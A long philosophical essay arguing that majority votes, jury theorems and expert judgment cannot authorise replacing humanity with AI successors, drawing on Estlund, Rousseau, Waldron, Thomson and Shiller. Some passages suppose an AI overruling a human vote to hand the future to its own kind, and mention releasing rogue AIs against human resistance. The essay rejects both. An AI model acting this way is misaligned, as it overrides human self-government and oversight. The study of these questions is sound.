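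The steps may also be harder to reverse than they look. By the time machines grew most of the food, few people might remember how to farm. If each of ten steps carried a 10% risk of making a return impossible, there would be about a 65% chance that people could not go back after the tenth, and they might not notice when that happened. A trial may not be reversible at all for the successors, because ending it could mean killing them if they turned out to be conscious.

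Voters could reduce these risks by agreeing before a trial began on the conditions for stopping it, making sure people kept essential skills, and giving the power to stop the trial to people who had opposed it. That would preserve the critics Anderson's account depends on, at least until the last step. Handing over the whole future would still go beyond anything the trials had tested, since humans could object and be heard during every earlier trial.

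## Does being probably right give a majority authority?

Suppose that every doubt so far about voters' competence and independence is unfounded. The world votes yes, and the majority is probably right that a future with AI successors would be better. According to step 5 of the argument, being probably right gives the majority authority over everyone who voted no.

The people who voted no might have reason to change their minds, or a duty to go along with the result, and either can be true without the other. If you describe your marriage on an internet forum and 45 of 50 strangers think you should leave, that may be decent evidence that you should, but it doesn't oblige you to. And a driver can have a duty to keep to a speed limit that she rightly thinks is too low. Jury theorems bear only on what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they concern whether decisions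 are correct, not whether they are democratically legitimate.

In the opening chapter of *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by commanding them. He defines legitimacy as moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A parliament's authority would give you a duty to pay a tax it passed, while its legitimacy would permit it to jail you for not paying. Successionists would mostly need legitimacy, because a company that replaced humanity would need moral permission to proceed despite its opponents but wouldn't need them to do anything.

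### Rousseau on the outvoted

Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to reach both conclusions with one argument. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he asks how people can be free if they have to obey laws they voted against. He answers that citizens in the assembly vote on whether a proposal fits the general will (roughly, what all citizens want as members of the community), not on whether they like it. Someone who loses the vote therefore learns that he was mistaken about the general will. If his side had won, he would have got the opposite of what he really wanted and would not have been free.

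Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, interpret this using Condorcet's theorem. They find three claims in Rousseau: there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and the most reliable way to find it is a vote of the assembly in which all citizens try to identify it and vote accordingly. Condorcet's model shares these assumptions, so the theorem could explain why citizens should take being outvoted as a sign that they were wrong.

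Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) debate this reading in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*. Estlund accepts its main point, that Rousseau's voters give their opinions on an independent fact. Waldron objects that Rousseau doubted whether voters were better than chance, as the theorem requires. Rousseau wrote of a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it. Condorcet had doubts too, expecting large assemblies to combine "great ignorance with many prejudices". He thought that no people known to history should vote on anything beyond security, liberty and property, which they could judge well enough from their own interests. Being replaced certainly affects people's security, but their interest in avoiding it can't help them judge whether machines are conscious.

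*Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues that Rousseau took the majority's opinion to constitute the general will, not just to be evidence of it. Losing voters would then be mistaken by definition, and the jury theorem would have nothing to explain. This reading is hard to reconcile with Rousseau's own warning that his argument works only while the general will resides in the majority, which suggests that the majority's opinion and the general will can differ.

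Rousseau also set conditions that would be hard to meet in a vote on AI successors. He wrote that the more serious a question is, the closer the vote should be to unanimous, and that a majority of one is enough only when people have to decide at once. Whether to replace humanity is about as serious as a question can be, and we would usually have time to wait. Rousseau thought that founding a political community required unanimous consent. People who oppose the founding don't prevent it, but they stay outside the new community as "foreigners among citizens". Opponents of AI successors could not stay outside in this way if humanity were replaced.

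### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that Rousseau was wrong to base the duty to obey on the majority's being correct. Under this view, which Estlund calls a correctness theory of legitimacy, a mistaken law binds nobody, so a voter who thinks a law is mistaken will also think she may ignore it. To give her a reason to obey, the theory's defenders have to persuade her that the majority is almost certainly right and she is wrong.

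Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone a right to rule, is easiest to see in medicine. It would be stupid to decide a patient's treatment by popular vote when we could ask a doctor, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical skill. A surgeon who is 99% sure that an operation would help still has no right to perform it on a competent adult who refuses. If ten thousand other surgeons voted for the operation, we could be more confident that it would help, but the patient still would not have consented.

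Politics is harder because most people have never consented to their government, so its authority over them must have some other source. Estlund sees why people think that source is knowledge. If some of us know what we should all do, there seems to be a strong reason to give them the power to make sure we do it.

In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), an online magazine, Estlund considers the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, they could decide that for themselves. The argument is no better with "economists" or "the majority" in place of "Catholics".

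Estlund proposes instead that knowledge can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to that knowledge, including many who are wrong about the issue itself. He doesn't count objections from crazy or vicious points of view, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others. A successionist might say that loyalty to the human species is the same kind of prejudice, so objections based on it shouldn't count either. But someone who wants humanity to continue isn't claiming a right to rule anyone. The comparison with racism would be much fairer if she wanted to enslave conscious machines that already existed.

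In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" is a much better answer to "What makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is justified, which is what it should prove. Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) adds that majorities also boss people about, so a panel of economists that stops a majority from imposing a tariff is protecting consumers from that majority. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agrees that a majority bosses people just as much as such a panel would, and says that he does not object to bosses as such. He thinks "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a good answer.

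Caplan is right that numbers alone are a poor answer. A defender of majority authority has to say what else a vote contributes.

### A fair procedure that does better than chance

Estlund's own answer is epistemic proceduralism. He first argues that fairness isn't enough. Tossing a coin between two laws would be perfectly fair, and much cheaper than an election, but it would give us no strong reason to obey the winning law. So he thinks we value voting partly because we expect people's views to be a better guide than a coin toss.

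His model is the jury trial. If a jury acquits a man, his neighbours have a duty not to punish him themselves, and if it convicts him, the jailer has a duty not to let him out. Within limits, these duties hold even when the jury is wrong. But it is hard to see why they would hold if trials convicted people at random. The general reliability of trials helps give each verdict its authority, including the mistaken ones.

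Estlund thinks democratic laws work in the same way. They bind people because they come from a fair procedure that does better than chance at reaching the right decision, and better than any other procedure acceptable from every reasonable point of view. If a parliament passes a tax law after a proper debate, you have a duty to pay even if the law charges you somewhat more than is just. You can still say, perhaps correctly, that the law is unjust.

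A procedure can meet this standard without being very accurate. Suppose voters in a huge electorate have, on average, a 51% chance of being right on each of 60% of the questions they vote on, and a 30% chance on each of the rest. They are right only about 43% of the time overall, but if their votes on each question are independent, the majority is right 60% of the time. Under a correctness theory, four in ten of this majority's decisions would have no authority, while under Estlund's theory nearly all of them could be binding.

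We still need a reason why anybody has to obey such a procedure. Estlund's reason is what he calls normative consent, the idea that you can't escape an obligation by wrongly refusing to take it on. Suppose a friend who has helped you a lot recently asks you to spend an afternoon cleaning his garage under his direction, and it would be wrong to say no. Estlund thinks you then have a duty to follow his directions even if you do say no. Similarly, a world without public courts would be a humanitarian disaster, so it would be wrong to refuse to accept the authority of a decent jury system. He argues that the same is true of a decent democracy.

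### Could this cover a vote on AI successors?

Epistemic proceduralism could give authority to a majority vote against AI successors. If a government held a fair vote and then banned companies from building them, a successionist engineer could think the majority had made a terrible mistake and still have a duty to stop work. The ban would require her only to refrain from building them, and a later vote could lift it.

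A majority in favour of AI successors would need more than normative consent to justify replacing people who objected. Normative consent can give you a duty to clean your friend's garage, but it doesn't let him force you to do it. If you are wrong to refuse to lend him your car, he still may not take it. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, says that normative consent is plausible for authority but not for "coercion or other invasive actions". He thinks democracies may enforce their laws, but only with a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view. Replacing people who objected would be extremely invasive, so normative consent could at most give them a duty to step aside.

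Even that duty would exist only if it were wrong of them to refuse to let a vote decide. Everybody needs some system for dealing with crime, but humanity can carry on without a procedure for authorising its own replacement. A successionist could point to trillions of happy lives that would never begin, but reasonable people disagree about whether those lives would justify ending humanity.

The vote would also have to do better than chance, and people would have to be able to recognise this without first agreeing on who is wise. Estlund suggests this might be likely if everyone may take part and the participants come from varied backgrounds, care about justice more than their own group's advantage, share a conception of justice, and judge arguments without regard to who makes them. They would also be healthy and safe enough to have time for politics. A worldwide electorate would be varied,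 but it would not share a conception of justice, and many of its members would be too poor or unsafe to study the question.

Estlund admits there must be limits to how unjust a binding law can be, though he doesn't say exactly where they are. In his tax example, he assumes the law still leaves you enough for a decent life. A mistaken vote to replace humanity would not leave people that much, and no later parliament could repeal it.

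Estlund also describes a procedure called Queen for a Day, in which one voter, chosen by lot, decides. It is fair, and it does better than a coin toss if most voters do. He knows of no strong moral argument against it, and would prefer an ordinary vote only if it were more accurate. In one of the earlier examples of misleading shared evidence, a random voter was right 54% of the time and the majority of a huge electorate only 30%. In that case, epistemic proceduralism would favour letting one randomly chosen voter decide whether to replace humanity. Most people would find this outrageous, which suggests that they want a majority's agreement for some reason other than its accuracy.

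### If the best judge were an AI

A successionist might avoid these difficulties by going back to the simpler view that being probably right is enough for authority. But on that view, a machine more reliable than the majority would have the stronger claim to it.

Suppose the majority is right about such questions 70% of the time and an advanced AI is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is correct. People vote against AI successors, and the AI judges that the successor future would be better. If both answers were equally likely at the start and the errors are independent, there is about an 89% chance that the AI is right. On the simpler view, the AI would then have authority to overrule the vote and hand the future to its own kind, and the vote would count only as minor evidence.

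An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, defends part of this reasoning. It proposes handing important decisions to AI systems with better moral judgment than ours, though its author told readers that we should do this only with guarantees that the systems were wise and virtuous. Readers objected that nobody could test an AI's moral judgment without already knowing the right answers, and that whoever controlled such a system could rewrite its values once it was in power. The first objection also applies to testing voters' moral judgment.

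An epistemic democrat could correctly reply that the AI's claim to rule fails Estlund's test of general acceptability, because reasonable people will dispute its expertise. But the majority's claim to rule as an expert fails the same test, because reasonable people in the minority will dispute the majority's expertise. Estlund says that any list of criteria for deciding whether the average voter is better than chance will be as controversial as the choice of a moral expert.

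An AI may have a conflict of interest when it judges whether AIs should take over, but human voters have a stake in the answer too. Any loss of accuracy from self-interest is already included in our assumption that the AI is right 95% of the time. If we would exclude an interested judge even when her ruling was sure to be correct, as many people would, then we care about the fairness of a procedure as well as its accuracy.

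Other critics of majority rule think the most competent should have more power. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, and more recently the philosopher Jason Brennan has defended rule by the competent. Someone who agrees with them, or with Caplan's remark about knowing best, could consistently welcome a more competent AI as ruler. But that position gives up majority authority. A compromise that gave AI systems votes alongside humans would be easy to abuse. One of Forethought's readers warned that powerful people would quickly create large numbers of digital minds to vote in their interests.

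Rousseau separated knowledge from authority in a way that might still be useful. To make up for the people's poor judgment, he imagined a lawgiver of superior intelligence, "beholding all the passions of men without experiencing any of them". This lawgiver sounds a little like the AI that handoverists hope for. But Rousseau also held that any law the people had not ratified in person was void, so his lawgiver could draft a nation's constitution but could not impose it.

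### Should a dissenter change her mind?

Even if a voter has no duty to obey the majority, she might still have a duty to give its view some credence. Estlund doubts that a majority's reliability could create this duty on a moral question. The jury theorem supports trusting a large majority only if voters are better than chance, and she may have no better grounds for believing that they are than for believing that the majority is wrong. In that case, her disagreement is a good reason to doubt that the voters are reliable.

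This shows that she needn't give in completely, but she still has reason to take the vote into account. In the earlier example, where the possibility of misleading shared evidence capped accuracy at 70%, a yes vote still raised a doubter's estimate from 20% to 37%.

Estlund has a stranger argument for cases in which nobody doubts the source. In his example, you have a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on which you have no strong opinion, and you know that exactly 999 are true. You cut the deck and the card reads "Physician-assisted suicide is sometimes morally permissible". Estlund thinks you could reasonably say that the card is almost certainly correct, but that assisted suicide still doesn't seem permissible to you, so you don't accept that it is. This attitude would make no sense if the card had given the height of a mountain.

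It is odd to call a statement almost certainly true and not believe it, even a moral one. You can't learn from the card why assisted suicide is permissible, so you couldn't explain the judgment to a friend or work out which cases it covers. You could still be right to bet on it. Estlund needs only the weaker claim that we can't expect every reasonable citizen to adopt a moral judgment just because it is probable, and the example does support that.

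John Rawls, whose work Estlund draws on, thought that citizens normally submit their conduct, but not their judgment, to democratic authority. In his doctoral dissertation, he observed that people have treated many exalted entities as moral authorities, but that we can always ask how we know such an entity will act rightly, and we always do. The same question applies to a majority of four billion people and to a superintelligent machine.

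The proposition about AI successors is only partly a moral claim, so a dissenter could defer on some parts and not others. If a reliable majority judged that the successors would be conscious, she could treat its verdict like the card about the mountain. But she could reasonably want to understand why the successors' happiness would make up for the end of humanity before she agreed with a majority that said so.

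She can also consider what deferring would lead her to do. If a card from Estlund's deck read "It is wrong to eat octopus", a diner who couldn't see why might sensibly order something else, because she would lose very little if the card was the false one. A successionist who loses a vote has a similar reason to hold back, even if she can't see where her argument fails. An opponent who loses the vote would need to be far more confident in the majority before helping to replace humanity.

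## The reply that replacement is a question of rights

A voter can be certain that AI successors would be better and still refuse to help replace humanity. She may think that living people have rights that hold whichever future is better. She objects to step 6 of the argument, which extends a majority's authority to replacing people, and her objection could succeed even if every earlier step is sound.

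The reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Living people have claims to life, to the security of their bodies, and to a share in governing themselves.
2. These claims don't lapse just because something more valuable could take people's place.
3. So replacing people could be wrong even if the successor future would be better.

If you have a claim to life, other people owe it to you not to kill you. Someone who kills you wrongs you in particular, whatever other effects the killing has.

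Successionists are most likely to attack the second premise. *Animal Business*, a study of what companies owe to animals, describes a similar dispute about farming. If all that matters is the total amount of welfare, a farmer who kills a contented hen and breeds an equally contented one has done nothing bad. The philosopher Chappell answers with the example of a rescuer with enough anti-venom to save only one of two poisoned people. The rescuer would find the choice horrible, although she saves one life either way. This suggests that each person matters separately, and that a benefit to one doesn't make up for a loss to the other.

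Chappell still allows trade-offs between people, so his example isn't enough to establish the second premise. It shows that a happy successor wouldn't compensate you for your death, but it leaves open whether the successor's happiness could justify killing you.

### The surgeon and the five patients

The best-known case on this question comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Futility Closet's *The Greater Good* (2011) quotes the version in her paper *The Trolley Problem* (1985). A surgeon whose transplants always succeed has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he refuses.

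Most people think a surgeon may not cut up one person to save five others. They can think this and still agree that it would be better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. If nearly everyone in the hospital voted that this outcome was better, they might well be right, but their vote wouldn't give the surgeon permission to operate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses this case to distinguish two kinds of moral theory. Consequentialists judge choices solely by their results, so they seem committed to letting the surgeon operate if nothing else is at stake. Deontologists think some choices are wrong however good their results are.

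Replacement is harder to justify than the transplant in one respect. The five patients already exist and will die if the surgeon does nothing, whereas we leave nobody to die if we never build AI successors. But the possible benefit of replacement is far larger than four extra lives, and successionists can argue that this makes up for the difference.

Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in cards, where the lowest trump beats the highest card of any other suit. He meant that a right defeats the ordinary argument that violating it would benefit people on the whole. If you lost your right to speak whenever silencing you would make your neighbours slightly happier, the right wouldn't protect you when you needed it. Dworkin accepted that a government might override some rights to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe.

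### What each kind of replacement would infringe

People could lose their place to AI successors in very different ways, and the rights at stake depend on which way it happens.

| How AI successors take over | Life | Bodily security | Share in self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone kills everybody | Infringed | Infringed | Infringed |
| Someone sterilises people by force | Not infringed | Infringed | Infringed if they had no say |
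| People live on at the margins, without power | Perhaps not infringed | Perhaps not infringed | Infringed unless they gave it up |
| Competition from machines slowly pushes people aside | Depends on whether they can still live | Perhaps not infringed | Infringed if they can no longer change course |
| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Not infringed | Not infringed | Not infringed |

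The third row matters because even comfortable survivors could have grounds for complaint, according to the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. As Rost explains, Pettit thinks you are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so would be people fed and housed by gentle AI systems, unless they could effectively challenge what the systems did.

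In the fourth row, it is unclear who would be doing wrong. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for a future that humans and AI systems share, warns that replacement may happen because people stand by while economic forces erode human influence. Many deontologists think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On that view, a government that only watched might have done less wrong than one that sent out killer robots. But companies that built and sold the machines would have actively contributed to the replacement.

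A company that designed its successors to replace people would have a poor excuse if it said that it had only enabled them to take over and that they did the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which helping someone else do harm is less strictly forbidden than doing it yourself. In its example, you may drive terrorists to where they can kill a policeman if they will otherwise kill your family, although you may not kill him yourself. But the successors would be carrying out the company's own plan, and the company would not have acted under threat.

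A more tempting excuse is that AI will displace humanity whatever any one engineer does. Many people think you may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one, because the danger already exists and you are only redirecting it. Some also think you may hasten a death that is about to happen anyway, as when a climber cuts the rope to a partner who is already falling and dragging her down. An engineer who thinks displacement is inevitable might likewise see her work as steering the trolley towards better successors.

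The climber's excuse depends on the danger being unavoidable. She didn't push her partner off the cliff, but engineers who say that nobody can stop AI successors may be helping to create them. If each of a hundred laboratories keeps working because the other ninety-nine will, each can correctly say that it couldn't have prevented the result alone. But they could have prevented it together, so the result wasn't inevitable in the way that the partner's fall was.

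### Voting on whether replacement is permissible

If rights are the problem, we could change the ballot to ask whether a specified way of replacing humanity would be permissible. If there are moral facts, they may include facts about what rights people have, as well as facts about which future is better. Voters who were independent and better than chance at judging rights could then find out by majority vote what those rights allowed.

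Jeremy Waldron has given the best-known defence of letting majorities decide disputed rights. He observes that reasonable people disagree about which rights we have. Even if rights limit what a majority may do, someone has to decide where the limits are. Judges disagree about this too, and they settle it by voting among themselves, sometimes by five to four. Waldron thinks a vote among citizens or their representatives shows more respect for everyone's judgment.

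His defence applies to societies with working elections and courts, in which most people care about rights and disagree about them in good faith. No such society includes the whole world. The defence also rests more on respect for voters than on their accuracy. Respect can explain why I should put up with a decision I think is wrong, but it doesn't make the decision more likely to be right.

Dworkin thought majority rule alone was not democracy. A majority may speak for a community only if the community treats all its members as equals, and a vote can't establish that it does. Thomas Christiano reaches a similar limit from his idea of public equality. He argues that a democratic assembly gets its authority from publicly treating citizens as equals, so it has no authority to take away some citizens' vote or basic liberties.

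A successionist might reply that replacement would treat everyone equally, since it would replace all of us. But suppose a parliament votes by 60% to 40% to abolish elections for ever. Every citizen loses the same thing, yet the 40% have lost the standing that gave the parliament authority over them, and they can never win it back. A vote to replace humanity would do this to everyone who voted no, and would usually take much more from them. Any people who survived under AI rule might not be able to tell whether the AI systems were treating them as equals. Rost points out that this would be hard to judge when the rulers were far more capable than the people they ruled.

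Voters' own interests can also bias their judgments about rights. Suppose that, whether or not a plan violates rights, 80% of the voters it would harm call it impermissible, as do 30% of those it would benefit. If the plan would harm 70% of voters and benefit the other 30%, then 65% of voters call it impermissible and it loses. If it would harm 30% and benefit 70%, only 45% call it impermissible and it passes. The result depends on how many people would gain, so we learn nothing from it about whether the plan violates anyone's rights.

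Waldron answers that people don't always vote with the group they belong to. All-male parliaments, for example, gave women the vote. He can add that when everyone's rights are at stake, no neutral judge is available. Both points are good reasons not to assume that a majority will always sacrifice a minority. But rights matter most when a majority would gain by violating them, which is also when voters have the strongest motive to misjudge them.

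### When enough is at stake

Hardly anyone thinks that rights hold whatever the consequences. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a million, many people who side with the young man in the transplant case would reluctantly agree to it. Philosophers use the term threshold deontology for the view that rights outweigh ordinary benefits, but not once the good at stake passes some threshold. A successionist can argue that trillions of flourishing lives are well past it.

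So it matters again how much better the successor future would be. Our ballot records only whether voters think it would be better, so those who think it would be marginally better and those who think it would be vastly better both vote yes. Even a unanimous and correct yes would therefore leave open whether the improvement is large enough to pass the threshold.

We can add a threshold to the earlier calculation about the cost of being wrong. As before, P is the probability that the successor future would be better, G is the gain if it is, and L is the loss if it isn't. Let T be the amount of expected good that must be at stake before people's rights give way. Replacement is permissible only if P × G − (1 − P) × L is greater than T, which means

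$$P > \frac{L+T}{L+G}$$

If G is 9 and L is 1, the required probability is 0.1 when rights count for nothing, 0.5 when T is 4, and 0.9 when T is 8. Once T is as large as G, it would be wrong to replace people even if we were certain that the successor future would be better. A vote on the original proposition could at most help us estimate P. It would not help us estimate T, which people may disagree about even if they agree about everything else.

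The successionist may say that G is so large that the exact value of T hardly matters. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, estimate that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. Even a one in 10^40 chance of creating that many would be worth an expected 10^18 lives, over 100 million times the number of people alive today. If possible lives count towards the threshold in this way, anyone with a far-fetched plan to fill the universe could claim permission to kill us all, and the right would not protect us.

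Averting a disaster probably counts towards the threshold in a way that creating new happy people doesn't. Someone who would kill one person to save a million needn't agree to kill one person so that a million new people can come into existence. If we refused, the million in the first case would lose their lives, but nobody in the second case would lose anything.

The comparison changes if conscious AI systems already exist, because they could suffer and die, and they might have claims against us. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, who all argue that many animals and artificial beings do or may deserve much more moral consideration than they get. According to the review, their arguments point to radical change if taken at face value, but all three writers stop short of it. They may have lost their nerve, or they may have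 sensibly reasoned that an argument for sacrificing people to vast numbers of other beings probably contains a mistake.

Even if existing AI systems had rights, they would not be entitled to replace us. A refugee may have a claim to safety and a home, and her hosts may have to give up a good deal to provide them. But she has no claim to her hosts' lives, even if she would be happier in their house than they are.

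### Replacement without victims

Perhaps AI successors could replace humanity without infringing anyone's rights. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that we should engineer our own extinction once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently. He doesn't want anyone to be forced into this or to die for it. People could stop having children, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, while artificial creatures took humanity's place.

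His argument begins with the view, which most people hold, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves through pollution that leaves future generations a ruined climate. Yet our choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people born into that climate would not have existed if we had chosen differently. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. The wrong must therefore lie in creating people with bad lives when we could have created other people with better ones.

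Shiller then argues that it is hard to justify a duty not to worsen the lives of future generations without a similar reason to improve them. So when we can greatly improve their lives by giving up comparatively little, we should, even if this changes who those future beings are. He assumes that we will be able to build conscious minds with whatever morally relevant traits we like, and without our ageing, cruelty or self-defeating desires. On that assumption, he concludes that the best thing we could do for future generations would be to make them artificial.

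He answers several objections. If some struggle makes a life better, we could design creatures to have the right amount, which humans are unlikely to have ended up with by luck. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but designing new beings from scratch would probably be easier, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If we value humanity for adding to the diversity of the world, we could make artificial creatures more varied than people and keep a few small human communities as well.

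Shiller admits that critics may prefer to treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that we will ever make conscious machines, that we could know if we had, that anything could replace what is valuable about us, or that we owe much to the future.

Few people seem to have replied in print. Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* (2024) is the only work that the online archive PhilArchive lists as citing Shiller's paper. It argues that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this account, humanity would end if machines replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She suggests that it may matter to us that humans are the ones who sing, argue and make discoveries, even if it makes no difference from the point of view of the universe.

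This is an objection to Shiller's view of what is valuable. It doesn't show that anyone would be wronged if people stopped having children, and Finneron-Burns's earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), gives a reason to think that nobody would be. She takes a contractualist approach, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that, on this approach, extinction can be wrong because existing people would suffer pain, early death or psychological trauma, but not because civilisation would be lost or future people would never be born.

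Torres draws a similar line, using the philosopher David Benatar's distinction between "killing-extinction" and "dying-extinction". Torres thinks extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and so would see nothing bad in humanity ending because everyone had freely chosen not to have children.

Others find even a voluntary ending terrible. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider a successor only if some disaster has brought humanity close to extinction anyway. These are serious reasons to want humanity to continue, but they don't give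 you a right that your neighbours have children.

Shiller has described a kind of replacement to which the rights reply doesn't apply, but it depends on free choices that hardly anybody expects people to make. He says that nobody should be barred from having children, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people the final say. According to Torres, the smallest self-sustaining population may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people. Even if it is 40,000, humanity could continue if one person in 200,000 wanted children and the others let them live near one another. Shiller's plan would therefore succeed only if more than 99.999% of people chose not to have children.

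A majority vote couldn't make Shiller's plan work. If 80% of voters approved of it, the rest could keep having children, and within a few generations most people alive would be their descendants. The plan would fail unless the majority used force, which Shiller rules out.

The choices would also have to be free. Torres imagines a superintelligent machine that persuades everyone on Earth to stop having children. People have decided for themselves if it persuades them with good arguments, but not if it exploits each person's weaknesses. Poverty could also make the choice unfree. A couple who want a child but can't afford a home because data centres have taken the land and power have not freely chosen to give way to the machines.

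### If only outcomes matter

Consequentialists can reject the rights reply because they deny that rights have weight of their own. For them, the argument for following a majority depends on whether there is a fact about which future is better and whether voters can find it. If the earlier doubts about competence and shared evidence are sound, the argument fails for consequentialists too, without any appeal to rights.

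Some consequentialists try to make room for rights by counting violations among the bad things to minimise, but this is very different from respecting rights. Torres cites about 440,000 murders a year worldwide. If AI successors never murdered anyone, killing all 8.3 billion people now would mean fewer murders in the long run, provided that humanity would otherwise continue at that rate for more than about 19,000 years. Someone who takes rights seriously will not accept this as a reason for killing everyone.

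A more promising approach is to judge rules by their results, and individual acts by the rules. A rule that let surgeons kill healthy patients whenever this would save more lives would frighten people away from hospitals. A rule that let anyone confident of a better future replace humanity would be far more dangerous, because confident people are often wrong and nobody could correct this mistake. Consequentialists therefore have good reasons to defend something close to a right not to be replaced. Those reasons would weaken if judgments about which future is better became very reliable.

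People also disagree about how to compare populations. *Eigenism* discusses Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", in which enough lives barely worth living outweigh a smaller number of wonderful ones. If a billion joyful humans have lives worth 100 points each and 200 billion AI systems have lives worth one point each, the AI systems have twice the total welfare. Someone who cares about the total will prefer the AI systems, while someone who cares about the average will prefer the humans. Voters could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about whether to compare totals or averages.

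A consequentialist doesn't need the majority's permission. If she is confident that AI successors would be better, she can treat a no vote as weak evidence and carry on. *Eigenism* calls this the "temptation of replacement" and warns that utilitarians who think AIs have moral standing may try to release rogue AIs if people resist. It proposes that we judge the future as a trustee acting for the existing society would, rather than by comparing possible worlds from outside. This avoids the temptation, but only by giving up the impartial standpoint that leads many people to consequentialism.

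She would still have to count the effects of people's resistance. Torres (2026) claims in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want AI to take over, and complains that those who do have not thought hard about how the transition would happen. Torres cites no survey for the first claim. But even if only a tenth of humanity objected, that would be 830 million people, and trying to replace them could cause a catastrophe well before any successors flourished.

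### Why other people's votes can't give your consent

The transplant case would be very different if the young man had consented. Some people think he still couldn't give away his right to life. But if he could, his consent would change what the surgeon may do. Similarly, a guest you let into your house isn't a trespasser, because you gave her permission. You weren't reporting a fact that was already there, so it wouldn't help to ask whether you were right.

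Suppose 1,000 people who know the young man well vote on whether he would agree to give up his organs if he thought about it carefully. Their majority could be almost certain to be right, but the surgeon would still not have his agreement, just as a friend who knows you would lend her your car still has to ask you for it.

Votes can sometimes show that a person has consented. If a patient signed a consent form and later denies it, a jury may find that she did sign. But the jury can only find consent she has already given, and a mistaken verdict doesn't mean she consented. Before a referendum on AI successors, most people would not have agreed to anything, so there would be no consent for the other voters to find.

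A yes vote doesn't waive the voter's rights either. Someone who votes that the successor future would be better is giving an opinion about two futures, and she can hold that opinion while refusing to make way. The young man might agree that it would be better for the five patients to live. Taking part in the vote also doesn't commit her to accepting the result. If a gang lets you vote on whether it will rob you, you may well vote no in the hope of keeping your wallet, without agreeing to hand it over if you lose.

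Doctors sometimes act on what they think a patient would want, for example when she is unconscious and needs an operation. They do this because they can't ask her and are acting for her benefit. Most adults could say whether they agree to be replaced, and replacement would mainly benefit somebody else. Babies and small children couldn't say, but we can't assume they would agree to lose the rest of their lives.

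If replacement needs the consent of everyone it would kill or disempower, it will almost certainly never get it. Even if each person had a 99.9999% chance of agreeing, we would expect about 8,300 refusals among 8.3 billion people. A single person can reasonably have a veto over whether someone kills her. The objection that this gives every crank a veto would be a good one if the decision were where to build a railway, because governments can pay for the land, and people who lose the vote can keep living and campaign against the next railway.

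### What is left for majorities to decide

To claim a share in self-government is partly to claim a vote on such matters. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* reports that in 2016 Sam Altman spoke of letting people across the world elect representatives to a board that would govern OpenAI. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. The essay criticizes OpenAI for never creating the board and AI companies for never asking the public whether it wants their products. This criticism is fair even if the public would have answered wrongly, because people can have a right to be asked without being experts.

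Majorities could decide whether to ban AI successors, fund research on machine consciousness, or allow small trials that people could stop. Losing such a vote would disappoint a successionist and might put her out of work, but she would keep her life and her right to vote. A couple considering staying childless for Shiller's reasons could also treat a majority's view of the successor future as evidence, because the decision would still be theirs.

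Risk makes the boundary harder to draw. We let majorities approve roads and power stations, although some people will die because of them. If a majority approved an AI project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths would be 83 million, and people who had voted no would face the same danger. A power station that posed this level of risk to its neighbours would not get permission to open. There may be no exact probability at which imposing a risk on people violates their rights, but a project that isn't certain to kill anyone could still be far too dangerous for a majority to approve.

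The same rights could also limit what people may do to AI systems. If conscious machines with claims to life already existed, a human majority might vote that the world would be better without them. Even if the majority were right, that alone wouldn't give people permission to destroy them.
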